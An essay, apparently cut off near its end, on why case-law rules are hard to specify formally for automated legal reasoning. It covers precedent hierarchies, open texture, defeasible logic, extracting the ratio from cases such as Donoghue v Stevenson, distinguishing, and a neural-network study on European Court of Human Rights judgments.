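# Why case law makes legal rules hard to specify formally, and what that means for automating legal reasoning

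## Case law, statutes and what a formal specification is

Case law consists of past court decisions that later courts must follow, or usually do. A statute is law that a legislature has enacted in a fixed text. In England and countries that took their legal systems from it, such as the United States, judges made much of the law of contract, property and accidental injury by deciding one dispute after another. They also settle what the words of statutes require.

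Attempts to put law into a form that a computer can apply are about as old as artificial intelligence. According to *How much of commonsense and legal reasoning is formalizable?* (Franklin, 2012), the early plan was to represent assertions about the world in symbolic logic and to draw inferences by applying formal rules to those representations. Statutes look well suited to this plan because they are already written as rules. Case law looks much less suited to it, and explaining why requires some legal vocabulary.

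### Statutes, precedents and the part that binds

Most court cases make no law, because the parties dispute only what happened and the court decides whose account to believe. A precedent, meaning a past decision on a point of law that has authority in later cases, arises only when the parties dispute the law itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives an example about a trust, an arrangement in which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. A trustee wrongly gives trust property to someone who pays nothing for it but acts in good faith. The beneficiary sues to recover the property, and the recipient argues that the trustee had the legal power to transfer it. Suppose the court rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust and without paying must return it. That ruling is the ratio decidendi, or ratio, the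 part of the judgment's reasoning that binds later courts. If the judges also say what they would have done had the recipient paid half the price, that remark is obiter dicta, which later courts may follow or disregard.

Stare decisis is the doctrine that courts follow precedents. It is strong in common-law systems, which descend from England's, and courts there must follow a binding precedent even when they think it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a gap in a defence lawyers often give of this rule, that a duty to follow only correct decisions would add nothing because those decisions merely apply law that courts must apply anyway. The law sometimes permits more than one outcome, for instance when the opposing arguments are equally strong, and a court that picks one changes the law without making an error. So even a flawless description of yesterday's law can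 be out of date today without any court having made a mistake.

### Which courts bind which

In *Willers v Joyce* (2016), the UK Supreme Court outlined the hierarchy of courts in England and Wales. On points of law, Supreme Court decisions bind all the courts below. Court of Appeal decisions bind High Court judges and circuit judges, and High Court decisions bind circuit judges. American federal courts have a similar hierarchy, in which trial judges must follow the court of appeals for their region.

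The rules on whether a court must follow its own earlier decisions are less tidy. High Court judges should generally follow one another but need not. The Court of Appeal must follow itself, with three exceptions that it laid down in 1944: it may choose between two of its own decisions that conflict, it must not follow a decision that conflicts with one from the highest court, and it may disregard a decision that an earlier panel reached *per incuriam* (in ignorance of a binding authority). The House of Lords, the highest court until the Supreme Court replaced it in 2009, used to treat its own decisions as binding. In 1966 its judges announced that they would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They have since insisted that a new panel's disagreement with a decision is not enough to justify departing from it. Depriving an earlier decision of its authority in this way is called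 overruling, and only some courts have the power to do it.

Most of this would be easy to program. A ranked list of courts can show which courts bind which others, and the Court of Appeal's exceptions at least come as a list. The 1966 formula is harder because a program can't work out from any description of the facts of a case when departure will appear right to the judges. It is therefore hardest to specify how the court with the greatest power to change case law will use that power.

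### Civil-law systems

Most of continental Europe and South America has civil law, a tradition with Roman roots that puts contract, property and family law mainly into codes. In formal terms, it differs sharply from common law. Eisenberg writes in *Legal Reasoning* that a single appellate precedent is law in a common-law system but not in a civil-law system. In France, a decision of the ordinary courts interprets the law but in principle applies only to the case at hand, according to the French government's account on the European e-Justice Portal's *National legislation* page.

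In practice, civil law is closer to the common law than this suggests. Eisenberg cites a finding by Robert Alexy and Ralf Dreier that Germany's highest courts cite precedents in at least 95 percent of their cases. Many civil-law systems also recognise *jurisprudence constante*, under which a consistent line of decisions carries great weight even though no single decision in it is formally binding.

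A French adoption case shows how much case law can change the effect of a statute. Article 365 of the Civil Code gives an adopter sole parental authority over the child, unless the adopter is married to the child's parent. It does not ban adoption by an unmarried partner. But from 2007 the Cour de cassation, the highest of the ordinary courts, consistently held that such an adoption harms the child when the parent means to go on raising the child, because the parent would lose authority, so the courts refused these adoptions. When two women challenged the article, the Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2010-39 QPC of 6 October 2010* (2010) treated it as prohibiting such adoptions in principle and upheld it on that interpretation. A program based only on the text of article 365 would not have included the prohibition.

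The American state of Louisiana, whose private law comes from France and Spain, sits between the common-law and civil-law traditions. Algero (2005), in *The Sources of Law and the Value of Precedent*, surveyed its judges and studied its case law. She found that lower courts there treat decisions of the state's supreme court as binding, although the civil code does not list judicial decisions as a source of law. She argues that common-law systems are loosening stare decisis while civil-law systems are giving precedent more weight. If she is right, the difficulty that case law creates for formal rules varies in degree from one system to another. Civil law also adds a small difficulty, because somebody has to judge when a run of decisions is long and consistent enough to count.

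### What a formal specification is

A formal specification states a rule in a formal language, precisely enough that a fixed procedure can derive the outcome from a description of the facts. Mathematically, it is a function f: D → O together with a way to compute f(d) for any description d, where D is the set of descriptions the language can express and O is the set of outcomes.

For the trust ruling, a description could record three yes-or-no facts: whether the defendant received trust property, whether the transfer was in breach of trust, and whether the defendant failed to pay. Of the eight possible descriptions, f maps the one with three yeses to "must return the property" and the other seven to "no duty under this rule".

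People who want a specification of the law usually want three distinct things from it. The notation c(d, t) stands for the outcome that the courts would reach on description d at time t.

- **Completeness:** f gives an answer for every d in D.
- **Correctness:** the answer agrees with the courts, so that f(d) = c(d, t) at the time of writing.
- **Correctness over time:** the agreement lasts, so that f(d) = c(d, t′) at later times t′ as well.

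Completeness is easy to achieve. The eight-row table is complete, and so is a function that always answers "no duty". Correctness is harder, partly because D leaves out facts that can matter. Two recipients might both fit the row with three yeses, even though one has since used the property as security for a loan. If the courts would order the first to return the property but let the one with the loan keep it, no function on D can be right about both, because D describes them identically. To distinguish them, whoever writes the specification would have to think of a fourth fact and add it.

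Defining c is also complicated because "what the courts would hold" can depend on which court is asked. *Willers v Joyce* describes a dispute over a company in liquidation, *Spectrum Plus*, in which the trial judge declined to follow two Court of Appeal decisions and instead followed a later Privy Council decision. The Privy Council is a final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries, and its rulings do not bind English judges. The Court of Appeal reversed the judge. The House of Lords then overruled the two earlier decisions and restored the judge's result, but a majority held that he had been wrong not to follow them. On the same facts, the legally correct outcome in the trial court was therefore the opposite of the correct outcome in the House of Lords. And where the law leaves two outcomes open, c(d, t) has no single value until a court chooses one.

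People doubted that such demands could be met long before computers existed. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who imagined a legal system in which every rule was perfectly precise and concluded that such "ideal completeness and correctness" was "not attainable in fact".

### Open texture

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example of a rule whose words don't settle every case. The rule forbids anyone to take a vehicle into the public park. It plainly covers cars, but it is debatable whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. On Hart's account, a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction cannot settle a penumbral case, because someone must first decide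 whether the object counts as a vehicle for the purposes of the rule.

Hart describes open texture, the property of a term that has clear cases but whose meaning does not settle how it applies to cases nobody foresaw. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, traces the idea to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, whose German phrase for it means the porosity of concepts. Open texture is easily confused with ambiguity and vagueness. An ambiguous word has separate meanings, as "pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for sheep, and context or a definition usually picks one. A vague word such as "tall" applies along a scale with no sharp cut-off, and a legislature can supply one by writing "over 180 centimetres". A definition does not remove open texture, because unforeseen cases can still arise. If a park bans vehicles and defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the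 ban covers motorised wheelchairs, which its drafters may not have meant to exclude.

Some philosophers count open texture as one more form of vagueness, and the label matters less than the remedy. Fuzzy logic, a standard formal treatment of vagueness, gives each object a degree of membership in a category. Franklin tries this on the park, with 1 for cars, perhaps 0.5 for motorcycles and 0.1 for roller skates, and finds that the numbers help little. What a judge wants to know is why the park bans vehicles, and if the reason is the risk of injury, that reason does more work than any score. (Hart, incidentally, lists the motorcycle among the clear cases.)

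Hart argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that the gaps come from more than wording. Legislators cannot know all the combinations of facts that the future will bring, so their aims are partly unformed. Those who banned cars for the sake of quiet never weighed quiet against children's pleasure in an electric toy car, so there is no earlier choice for a judge to discover. Legislators can still freeze the definition so that the rule decides every case, but they then settle some cases "in the dark", including cases they would have wanted to exclude. Of the three demands, a frozen definition meets completeness but fails correctness, unless the courts agree to apply it as rigidly as the program does.

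### Defeasible rules

Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that a rule's application could be uncertain even in core cases. His example was a working army truck that veterans mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, summarises Fuller's view as the claim that a rule's language alone never determines a legal outcome. One can reject that strong claim and still accept that a case like the truck may fall squarely under a rule's words and yet be an exception.

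A rule of this kind is defeasible, meaning that its conclusion holds unless an exception applies, and the exceptions need not all be listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts that Hart drew attention to such rules in law at a meeting in 1949. In his example, a claim can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of some further circumstance. Judges also work from the incomplete facts that the two sides choose to present, so they need to reach conclusions that a further fact would have changed.

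Ordinary deductive logic handles this badly because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. In symbols, if Σ ⊢ φ then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ, where Σ and Σ′ are sets of premises, φ is a conclusion and ⊢ means "proves". The premises "no vehicle may enter the park" and "this is a vehicle" prove that this vehicle may not enter. If we add the premise that it is an ambulance answering a call, the conclusion still follows. If we also add a rule that ambulances may enter, the premises contradict each other, and classical logic then lets us derive any statement.

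To build the exceptions into the rule, the drafter would need a full list of them, because a formula cannot end in "and so on". The rule would then bar a vehicle if it is not an ambulance, not a memorial, and not any of the other exceptions. Whoever applied the rule would have to establish every one of those negatives before turning away an ordinary car.

Logicians have built alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) surveys systems in which one infers that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraws the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Many of these systems also rank conflicting rules, for example by preferring the more specific rule, the later one, or the one from the higher authority, as lawyers commonly do. With such a logic, a drafter can add the ambulance exception without rewriting the ban, but the logic cannot produce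 an exception that nobody has yet stated.

### What case law adds

Open texture and unlisted exceptions affect every written rule, even a park by-law that no court has considered. On one view, little or nothing sets case law apart. Eisenberg argues that common-law reasoning is almost entirely the application of rules. He read all eighty-four common-law cases in three randomly chosen volumes of American case reports and found only three that reasoned by analogy and one that reasoned by similarity to an earlier case. In another decision, about a roofer paralysed in a fall from a ladder, he identifies nine rules that a Texas court took from precedents and applied in a single passage.

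This is good evidence against the view that judges constantly compare one set of facts with another, and Hart would have accepted a fair amount of it. He thought the English system of precedent had produced a vast number of rules as determinate as any in a statute. But Eisenberg's count records how judges justify decisions when they make them. It doesn't show whether the rule they applied will have the same content after the next appeal, and the third demand, correctness over time, depends on that.

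*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* says that precedent brings "indeterminacies of a more complex kind" than statutes do. A statute has an official text, but there is no uniquely correct wording of the rule in a precedent, though lawyers often agree on an adequate one. Courts bound by a precedent may also change its rule. They may narrow it by distinguishing, which means declining to follow the precedent because the new case differs in a way that matters. Hart held that the class of such differences "can never be exhaustively determined". Courts may also widen the rule by dropping a restriction that they decide was never required. Court decisions can also change what a statute requires without changing its words, as article 365 shows.

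When no court has interpreted a by-law, the doubt concerns the input, such as whether a particular thing is a vehicle. With case law, the function is also in doubt. Its outcomes depend on the case base B, the set of decided cases that count as binding, so we write it as f(d, B). Every new ruling on a point of law adds a member to B. The judges who decide the next dispute have some freedom over what the earlier cases amount to, and their choice then joins the case base for later judges. A program therefore can't stay current just by running a fixed procedure on the enlarged case base. The question is how much of the step from earlier cases to the next rule a formal specification can capture.

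## Finding the rule in a judgment

Courts publish their decisions as prose, so before a program can use a decision, somebody has to read it and write down the rule it is authority for.

### What a judgment contains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on precedent divides a typical common-law judgment into five parts. In the House of Lords' *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a leading case on liability for carelessness, they look like this:

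- **Facts:** In August 1928 a friend bought Mrs Donoghue a ginger beer at a café in Paisley, Scotland. The bottle was dark, opaque and sealed with a metal cap. She had drunk some when a decomposed snail floated out with the rest, and she fell ill.
- **Issue:** Mrs Donoghue had no contract with David Stevenson, who made the drink. Did he owe her any duty to take care?
- **Reasoning:** Five judges spent nearly forty printed pages on the question, much of it on earlier cases about guns, coaches, lamps and a hairwash.
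- **Ruling:** In such circumstances a manufacturer owes the consumer a duty to take reasonable care.
- **Result:** Mrs Donoghue won by three votes to two and could take her claim to trial. (The judges assumed that her allegations were true, so no court had yet found that there was a snail.)

Whoever encodes the case needs the ruling, and the difficulty is in the words "in such circumstances". Judges very rarely say which part of a judgment is the ratio, so readers construct it from the whole text. Even when a court states its ratio, the exact wording does not bind later courts. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law*, an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, examines four reasons for not simply copying the judge's stated rule. There may be no stated rule, the stated rule may be too wide or too narrow, or the judges of an appeal court may state unrelated rules.

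Lord Atkin, who wrote the best-known opinion in *Donoghue*, also warned against stating the law more widely than a case requires, because the wider statement may leave out something essential. He wrote that "the actual decision alone should carry authority".

### How general is the rule?

A reader can describe any fact more or less broadly. Mrs Donoghue's ginger beer was a beverage, more broadly an article for consumption, and more broadly still a product that can injure people if made carelessly. Each description gives a different rule. Let K stand for the conditions that these rules share: the maker prepared the thing carelessly, nobody had a reasonable chance to inspect it before use, it reached the user unchanged, and it injured the user.

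- **R1:** if the thing is a beverage and K holds, the maker is liable.
- **R2:** if the thing is an article for consumption and K holds, the maker is liable.
- **R3:** if the thing is any product that can injure when carelessly made and K holds, the maker is liable.

All three give the right answer for the snail. They disagree about other facts:

| Facts, with K true throughout | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
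| Ginger beer with a snail in it | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Bread with arsenic in it | No liability under this rule | Liable | Liable |
| Underpants with an irritant chemical in them | No liability under this rule | No liability under this rule | Liable |

Other facts raise the same problem as the drink. Suppose a reader lists ten facts of the case and may either drop each one or describe it at any of three levels of generality. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible rules, and all of them produce the correct result in *Donoghue*. Most are implausible because they depend on irrelevant facts, such as the ice cream in Mrs Donoghue's glass. But the reader can't rule them out from the result alone, and has to look at what the judges wrote.

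The judges worded the rule in several ways. Lord Atkin began by asking about "an article of drink", moved on to food, soap and ointment, said he was confining himself to "articles of common household use", and ended with a proposition about a manufacturer of "products". Lord Macmillan's version covered makers of "articles of food and drink". Lord Thankerton agreed entirely with Lord Atkin, but he thought the essential point was that Stevenson had deliberately prevented any inspection between the factory and the customer. The summary at the head of the Scottish report refers to a product "intended for human consumption", which is close to R2.

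The two judges who voted against Mrs Donoghue gave the widest version of the rule. Lord Buckmaster argued that her claim should fail because a duty of this kind would have to cover every manufactured article, and he saw no reason why it should not also cover a house.

Lord Atkin also stated a principle that is far more general than any of the three rules and isn't limited to manufacturers. People must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to their "neighbours", meaning those whom their conduct affects so closely that they ought to have them in mind. Justice Edelman of the Supreme Court of Western Australia observed in 2014 that this principle went further than the case's "narrow ratio", which he took to be the proposition about products.

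### The underpants

The third row of the table is a real case, the Privy Council's *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills Limited* (1935). In June 1931, Richard Grant, a doctor in Adelaide, put on new woollen underpants, and by evening his ankles itched. The rash spread and kept him in bed for seventeen weeks. The judges concluded that the garment contained sulphite, a chemical residue from processing the wool, because someone at the factory had been careless.

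The manufacturer's lawyers proposed narrower readings of *Donoghue*. One limited it to things people swallow. The judges saw no logical difference between a harmful thing taken internally and one applied to the skin, and they pointed to Lord Atkin's examples of soap and ointment. A more serious argument relied on the sealed bottle. Stevenson had kept control of his ginger beer until somebody opened it, whereas the underpants left the factory in paper packets that a shopkeeper would open. The company had already argued before the High Court of Australia, in *Australian Knitting Mills Limited v Grant* (1933), that a manufacturer is liable only if it prevents inspection, and Lord Thankerton's opinion gives that reading some support. The Privy Council rejected that reading because the article reached the user with the same defect it had when it left the maker.

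The Privy Council took Lord Atkin's sentence about "products" as the principle of the case. The panel included Lord Macmillan, who had written of food and drink three years earlier.

*Donoghue* gave readers some guidance about its rule before 1935. A careful reader in 1933 could have seen from the soap and the ointment that R1 and R2 were probably too narrow. R3 was the best guess available, but the reader could not have deduced it, because the court did not need those examples to decide a case about a drink, and a later court could have treated them as obiter dicta. *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* did not establish how far R3 reaches. When the company's lawyer asked about a ship's rudder with a hidden defect that fails after years at sea, the judges replied that it was enough to decide the case on its actual facts.

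### Facts or reasons

Legal scholars have looked for a general method of extracting the ratio. Arthur Goodhart proposed in 1930 that it consists of the material facts, meaning those the court treated as important, together with the outcome. He argued that the reasoning cannot be what binds, because many judgments contain little of it and still bind later courts. On the rival view, the court's stated arguments bind and the particular facts are secondary. *What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) associates this view with Lord Halsbury and his *Laws of England* (1907), and describes it as the conventional one.

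In the snail case, Goodhart's method discards Paisley, the friend and the ice cream, and keeps the careless manufacture, the lack of any chance to inspect, and the injury. But it doesn't settle whether the material fact about the bottle's contents is that they were ginger beer or that they were a product. Lücke considers Goodhart's theory the best explanation of the ratio so far, but finds it ambiguous here, because "facts" could mean the actual facts of the precedent or classes of facts. He prefers actual facts, which later judges extend by analogy.

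Both readings leave a difficulty for someone writing a program. If the facts are read as classes, the program can apply the rule by deduction, but a person must first choose the class. If they are read as the actual facts, nobody has to choose a class, but the program needs some measure of how similar the underpants in one case are to the ginger beer in another.

Halsbury's view works better for the level of generality in this case, because Lord Atkin's reasons extend beyond food. But the reader still has to decide which judge's reasons count and how general a rule to draw from them, since the neighbour principle is also part of the reasoning.

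In the House of Lords case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), Lord Diplock described how a judge converts past decisions into a proposition that a duty arises in all cases with characteristics A, B, C, D and so on, then checks whether the new case has each of them. The checking is mechanical once the list exists and its terms are clear, but the disputes in *Grant* were about what belonged on the list.

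### A statistical test of the two views

Valvoda and colleagues tried to settle the matter with data from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgments put the facts and the legal arguments under separate headings, so a program can easily separate the two. From about 11,000 cases in English, they kept the 9,585 that cited at least one other case in the collection.

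They trained neural networks to predict which Articles of the Convention the court would find violated. One network received only the facts of the new case. Another also received the facts and outcomes of the cases the court had cited, to represent Goodhart's view. A third received the new case's facts along with the cited cases' arguments and outcomes, to represent Halsbury's. If the cited cases' arguments improve the predictions more than their facts do, the arguments hold more usable information about the new outcome.

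The unit for this is the nat, which measures information with natural logarithms, as the bit does with logarithms to base 2. When an event happens to which a model had given probability p, the model's surprise is −ln p nats. A fair coin toss is worth about 0.69 nats. The researchers averaged the surprise over the test cases and measured how far the precedents reduced it:

| What the network saw | Average surprise (nats) | Reduction |
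|---|---|---|
| Facts of the new case only | 2.99 | – |
| Also the precedents' facts and outcomes | 2.81 | 0.18 |
| Also the precedents' arguments and outcomes | 2.68 | 0.31 |

The paper's abstract gives the reduction in uncertainty as 0.38 nats from the precedents' arguments and 0.18 from their facts, but its table of results has 0.31 for the arguments, which is also what the subtraction gives. By either figure, the arguments reduced uncertainty more. A reduction of 0.31 nats multiplies the network's probability for the true outcome by about 1.36 on (geometric) average, and a reduction of 0.18 multiplies it by about 1.20. Both gains are modest, since the arguments removed about 10 percent of the uncertainty that remained after reading the new case's facts, and the precedents' facts removed about 6 percent.

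The pattern varied by right. The arguments helped more on the prohibition of torture, while the facts helped more on the right to life and the prohibition of slavery. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges may fall back on comparing facts where a concept is hard to reduce to a clear legal test, but they had too few cases per Article to establish this.

I would not read the overall result as confirming Halsbury's theory of what is binding, and neither the court nor the method justifies that conclusion.

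The European Court of Human Rights has no formal doctrine of stare decisis, so it may use precedent differently from an English or American court. The cases in the study cited about ten others in the collection on average, but the network received only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of precedent text, roughly a page. The arguments, unlike the facts, discuss Articles of the Convention by name, which may have helped the network predict which rights were at stake.

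More basically, the experiment measures what one kind of network can extract from a text, and judges may use the same text differently. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) compared the two directly in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* and found that such models predict outcomes reasonably well but use precedent in a way "unlike that of human judges".

### Judges who agree on the result only

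Both views assume the court had one set of material facts or one line of reasoning. But appeal courts often have several judges, each of whom may write separately, and a single judge may give two independent grounds for the same result.

*Mullen v Barr*, a Scottish case of 1929, had both complications. Its facts were those of *Donoghue* with a mouse in place of the snail. The opinions in *Donoghue* record how the four judges voted:

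| Judge | Did the maker owe the consumer a duty? | Was carelessness proved? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Justice-Clerk | Left open | No | Maker |
| Lord Ormidale | No | No, if the point mattered | Maker |
| Lord Anderson | No | No, if the point mattered | Maker |
| Lord Hunter | Yes | Yes | Consumer |

The maker won by three to one, but it is unclear what the case decided. Only two of the four judges held that manufacturers owe consumers no duty. Three were prepared to find that nobody had proved carelessness, though two of them only as a fallback. The first ground gives a rule about every manufacturer in Scotland, but the second is little more than a finding about one firm's ginger beer.

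When Mrs Donoghue's claim reached the same court the next year, the majority dismissed it, following *Mullen*. The Lord Justice-Clerk now agreed that there was no duty. Lord Hunter dissented because, in his view, *Mullen* had been decided on the failure to prove carelessness. The judges disagreed about the ratio of a case they had decided themselves.

A program could adopt a convention for such cases, such as counting only grounds that a majority supports. It would need to match the relevant court's convention, and courts differ. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* describes how the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, began treating more of the statements in an opinion as binding. Its quantitative analysis suggests that the court then became more likely to follow its own precedents when the parties disputed which statements were binding. A clear convention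 therefore seems to help, but the same opinion can yield more binding law in one court than in another.

### Statutes need interpretation too

One reply is that statutes are no different in kind from precedents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the law a statute creates is not identical to its text either, and that lawyers have to derive it. According to the entry, the real difference is that legal systems have elaborate conventions for interpreting statutes but not for interpreting precedents. On this view, the law in precedents may be vaguer than the law in many statutes, but precedents can still create rules.

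The reply is right, but the conventions for interpreting statutes are less settled than it may suggest. English judges, for example, have disagreed about whether to consider a statute's social purpose from the start or only after finding its words ambiguous.

For formal specification, though, the difference in degree is large. Two people separately encoding the ban on vehicles in the park would both write the condition "is a vehicle" and could leave the user to apply it. If they had encoded *Donoghue* in 1932, one might have written "is a beverage" and the other "is a product", and one might have added "is sealed". They would have disagreed about which conditions the rule contains, and asking the user questions could not supply a missing condition.

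A rule from case law becomes easier to specify once later courts adopt a wording for it. After the Privy Council adopted Lord Atkin's sentence, lawyers had a wording to start from, much as they do with a statute. The hardest judgments to encode are recent ones that no later court has discussed and those, like *Mullen*, in which the judges disagreed.

Formal theories of precedent mostly do not cover how to find the rule in a judgment. Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, notes that John Horty and others who build such theories begin only after someone has sorted each case's features into those that make up the rule and those that the court found were outweighed. They therefore start with the kind of list that the parties in *Grant* disputed.

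## How later courts change a precedent's rule

Even when lawyers agree on the ratio of a precedent, a later court without the power to overrule it can still change the rule by distinguishing the new case. The new case meets every condition in the earlier rule, but the court identifies a further fact that the rule does not mention and holds that this fact justifies a different result. This narrows the rule, which no longer applies to cases with that fact.

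The philosopher John Horty illustrates this with two parents, Jo and Jack, who treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. One evening Emma, who has just turned nine, asks Jo if she can stay up and watch television. She has done her chores and her homework but has not finished her dinner. Jo agrees, and gives Emma's age as the reason. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same question. Max has also done his chores and not finished his dinner, but he has not done his homework, and Jack refuses for that reason.

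- **The rule before Max asks:** a child aged nine or over may stay up.
- **The rule afterwards:** a child aged nine or over may stay up, unless the child's homework is undone.

Max can fairly complain that he is over nine and that Jo said nothing about homework. Jack can answer that Jo had no reason to think about it, because Emma had done hers.

Courts can do the same with the trust ruling. Suppose a later recipient meets its three conditions (trust property, a breach of trust and no payment) but has since used the property as security for a loan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on precedent, the court may let this recipient keep the property. Its ruling would repeat the three conditions and add a fourth, that the recipient relied on the transfer in a way that would leave them worse off if they had to return the property. The entry therefore describes a court's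 duty as either following a binding precedent or distinguishing it.

### How a rule can bind the people who rewrite it

The American legal scholar Edward Levi wrote in 1949 that in case law "the rules change as the rules are applied". The English legal historian A. W. B. Simpson found this paradoxical, because lawyers say that rules bind the courts, but the courts can apparently alter a rule whenever they dislike its result. If Jack can add an exception each time he wants to refuse, it is hard to see how Jo's decision restricts him.

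Simpson's work suggested an answer, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out explicitly in 1979. A later court may change the rule only by adding a restriction that narrows it, and the narrowed rule must still support the outcomes of the original case and any later cases that relied on the rule.

All the replacements below would let Jack refuse Max, but two of them break one of the Raz/Simpson conditions:

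| Who may stay up under the new rule | Does it only narrow Jo's rule? | Does it still support Emma's outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Children of nine or over, unless their homework is undone | Yes | Yes |
| Girls | No, because it lets in a girl of seven | Yes |
| Children of nine or over who have finished dinner | Yes | No, because Emma had not finished hers |
| Girls of nine or over | Yes | Yes |

The conditions stop Jack from refusing Max merely for leaving his dinner, because Emma left hers and Jo still said yes. But they leave him a lot of freedom. Suppose the only facts are whether the child is nine or over and whether the chores, the homework and the dinner are done. These four facts give sixteen possible descriptions of a child, and Jo's rule covers eight of them. Jack's new rule has to keep Emma's description and drop Max's. It may keep or drop each of the other six, so he has 2⁶, or 64,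 rules to choose from.

These rules disagree about children who have not yet asked, such as a ten-year-old who has done the homework but not the chores. If Jo had already let such a child stay up because of the child's age, Jack would have to keep that description too, and he would have only 32 rules to choose from. Each decision that follows a rule therefore leaves later courts less room to narrow it.

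At one extreme, the new rule covers only the exact facts of the precedent. Leggatt (2024), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gives an example from 1959 in the lecture *Precedent in English Law*. Lord Denning disagreed with an earlier House of Lords decision about a paint shop, but the House could not overrule its own decisions at that time. He said the decision might bind the judges "if there is another such paint shop anywhere", but not otherwise. Leggatt calls this an extreme instance, and suggests that a strict doctrine of precedent encourages judges to treat differences between cases more readily as reasons not to follow a precedent.

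The last row of the table shows a separate weakness. "Girls of nine or over" meets both conditions, although nothing in the story suggests that sex has anything to do with bedtime. The conditions are about the form of the new rule, and a program could check them, but they don't require the new restriction to be sensible. Raz added that a court should adopt only the change that best improves the rule, but to check that, a program would need some measure of how good a legal rule is.

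Two other proposals would limit distinguishing further. The first would let a court add only the exceptions that the earlier court would have added if it had faced the new facts. The second would create a presumption against distinguishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects both as accounts of what courts do. Judges sometimes ask what the earlier court would have said, but they also distinguish cases without asking this, and they don't usually act as if they had to overcome a presumption.

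Judges' willingness to depart from precedent also varies by country. Duxbury (2011), in *Distinguishing, overruling and the problem of self-reference*, observes that lower-court judges in the United States have traditionally been far more willing than English ones to decline to follow a precedent, even when they have no power to overrule it. A program that used English cases to estimate the risk of a new exception could therefore be badly wrong about American cases.

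### The case for strict rules

Some legal theorists think courts should not distinguish in this way. Alexander and Sherwin (2004), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, argue that judges should treat the rules in earlier decisions as authoritative. Alexander and Sherwin (2010), in *Los jueces como creadores de reglas*, the Spanish translation of a later version of the essay, call these "serious" rules. On this view, a court must obey a serious rule or reject it. It may not weigh the rule against the merits of the case, or narrow it to avoid a bad result. In the household example, Max would be right, and Jack would have to let him stay up unless Jack was able and willing to overrule Jo.

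Alexander and Sherwin accept that a good rule will sometimes give a bad result, but they argue that judges who decide each case on its merits will make more mistakes, or worse ones. A judge sees the two parties in the courtroom but not the many other people who have made plans based on the rule, and so tends to undervalue their reliance on it. Letting judges depart from the rule only when it gives the wrong answer would not help, because they would identify those cases using the same fallible judgment that the rule was meant to replace.

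They also think that distinguishing leaves the precedent with almost no force. Suppose a court rejects a claim by a driver who was hurt when a car sold with defective tyres broke down on the road. A later judge wants to decide the other way in a similar case, and notices that this car was expensive. The earlier judgment did not give the car's price, so the judge can assume that the first car was not expensive and distinguish the case. Treating the price as irrelevant requires a reason, and if that reason is an unstated rule that the duty of care does not vary with price, then the judge is still constrained by a rule.

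Rigoni's *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy* (2014) reports another of their arguments, that the Raz/Simpson conditions are an illusion because a judge can reword any rule that fails them into an equivalent that passes. Jack, for example, could say that children of nine or over may stay up if they have finished their dinner or if it is the evening on which Emma asked. This rule narrows Jo's and supports the outcome in Emma's case, and Jack can still refuse Max because of his dinner. Nobody would take the date seriously as a reason, but the two conditions do not rule it out, so someone has to judge that it is irrelevant.

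The strict view would make case law much easier to formalise. Once somebody had identified the rule in each precedent, the case base would be a list of rules without hidden exceptions, and a program could apply them by ordinary deduction. A new decision could apply a rule, create one where none applied, or remove one, but it could not add an exception to a rule that the court still claimed to follow.

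Even then, somebody would have to find the rule, which for Alexander and Sherwin means working out what the earlier court intended. They also accept that such rules would not cover every case. Courts could still overrule precedents, and Alexander (2011), in *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength*, concludes that there is no algorithm for deciding when to do so.

A more basic objection is that courts do not work this way. Rigoni argues that strict-rule theories ignore distinguishing, an established feature of common-law reasoning. As Stevens explains, Alexander and Sherwin admit that their account cannot accommodate it, but they consider this a minor drawback because they think the alternatives fail to show how precedents constrain anyone. That is a reasonable position on how judges ought to behave, but someone writing a program to state the law in force needs to know what judges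 do. A program built on the strict view would report that Max could stay up, but Jack would rule against him.

The strict view might also provide less certainty than it seems to. Rigoni points out that a judge can avoid a strict rule by making insincere claims about what its words mean. A judge who is not allowed to add an exception for borrowers could claim instead that a recipient who has taken on a loan has, in a sense, "paid". The result would be the same, but the exception would be harder to find because it would be hidden in the meaning of a word.

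### Precedents as decisions about reasons

In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), Grant Lamond argues that precedents do not create rules. On his account, a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. The ratio records which facts the court found sufficient for the result, given the other facts of the case, so it does not settle a later case that shares those facts but differs in others.

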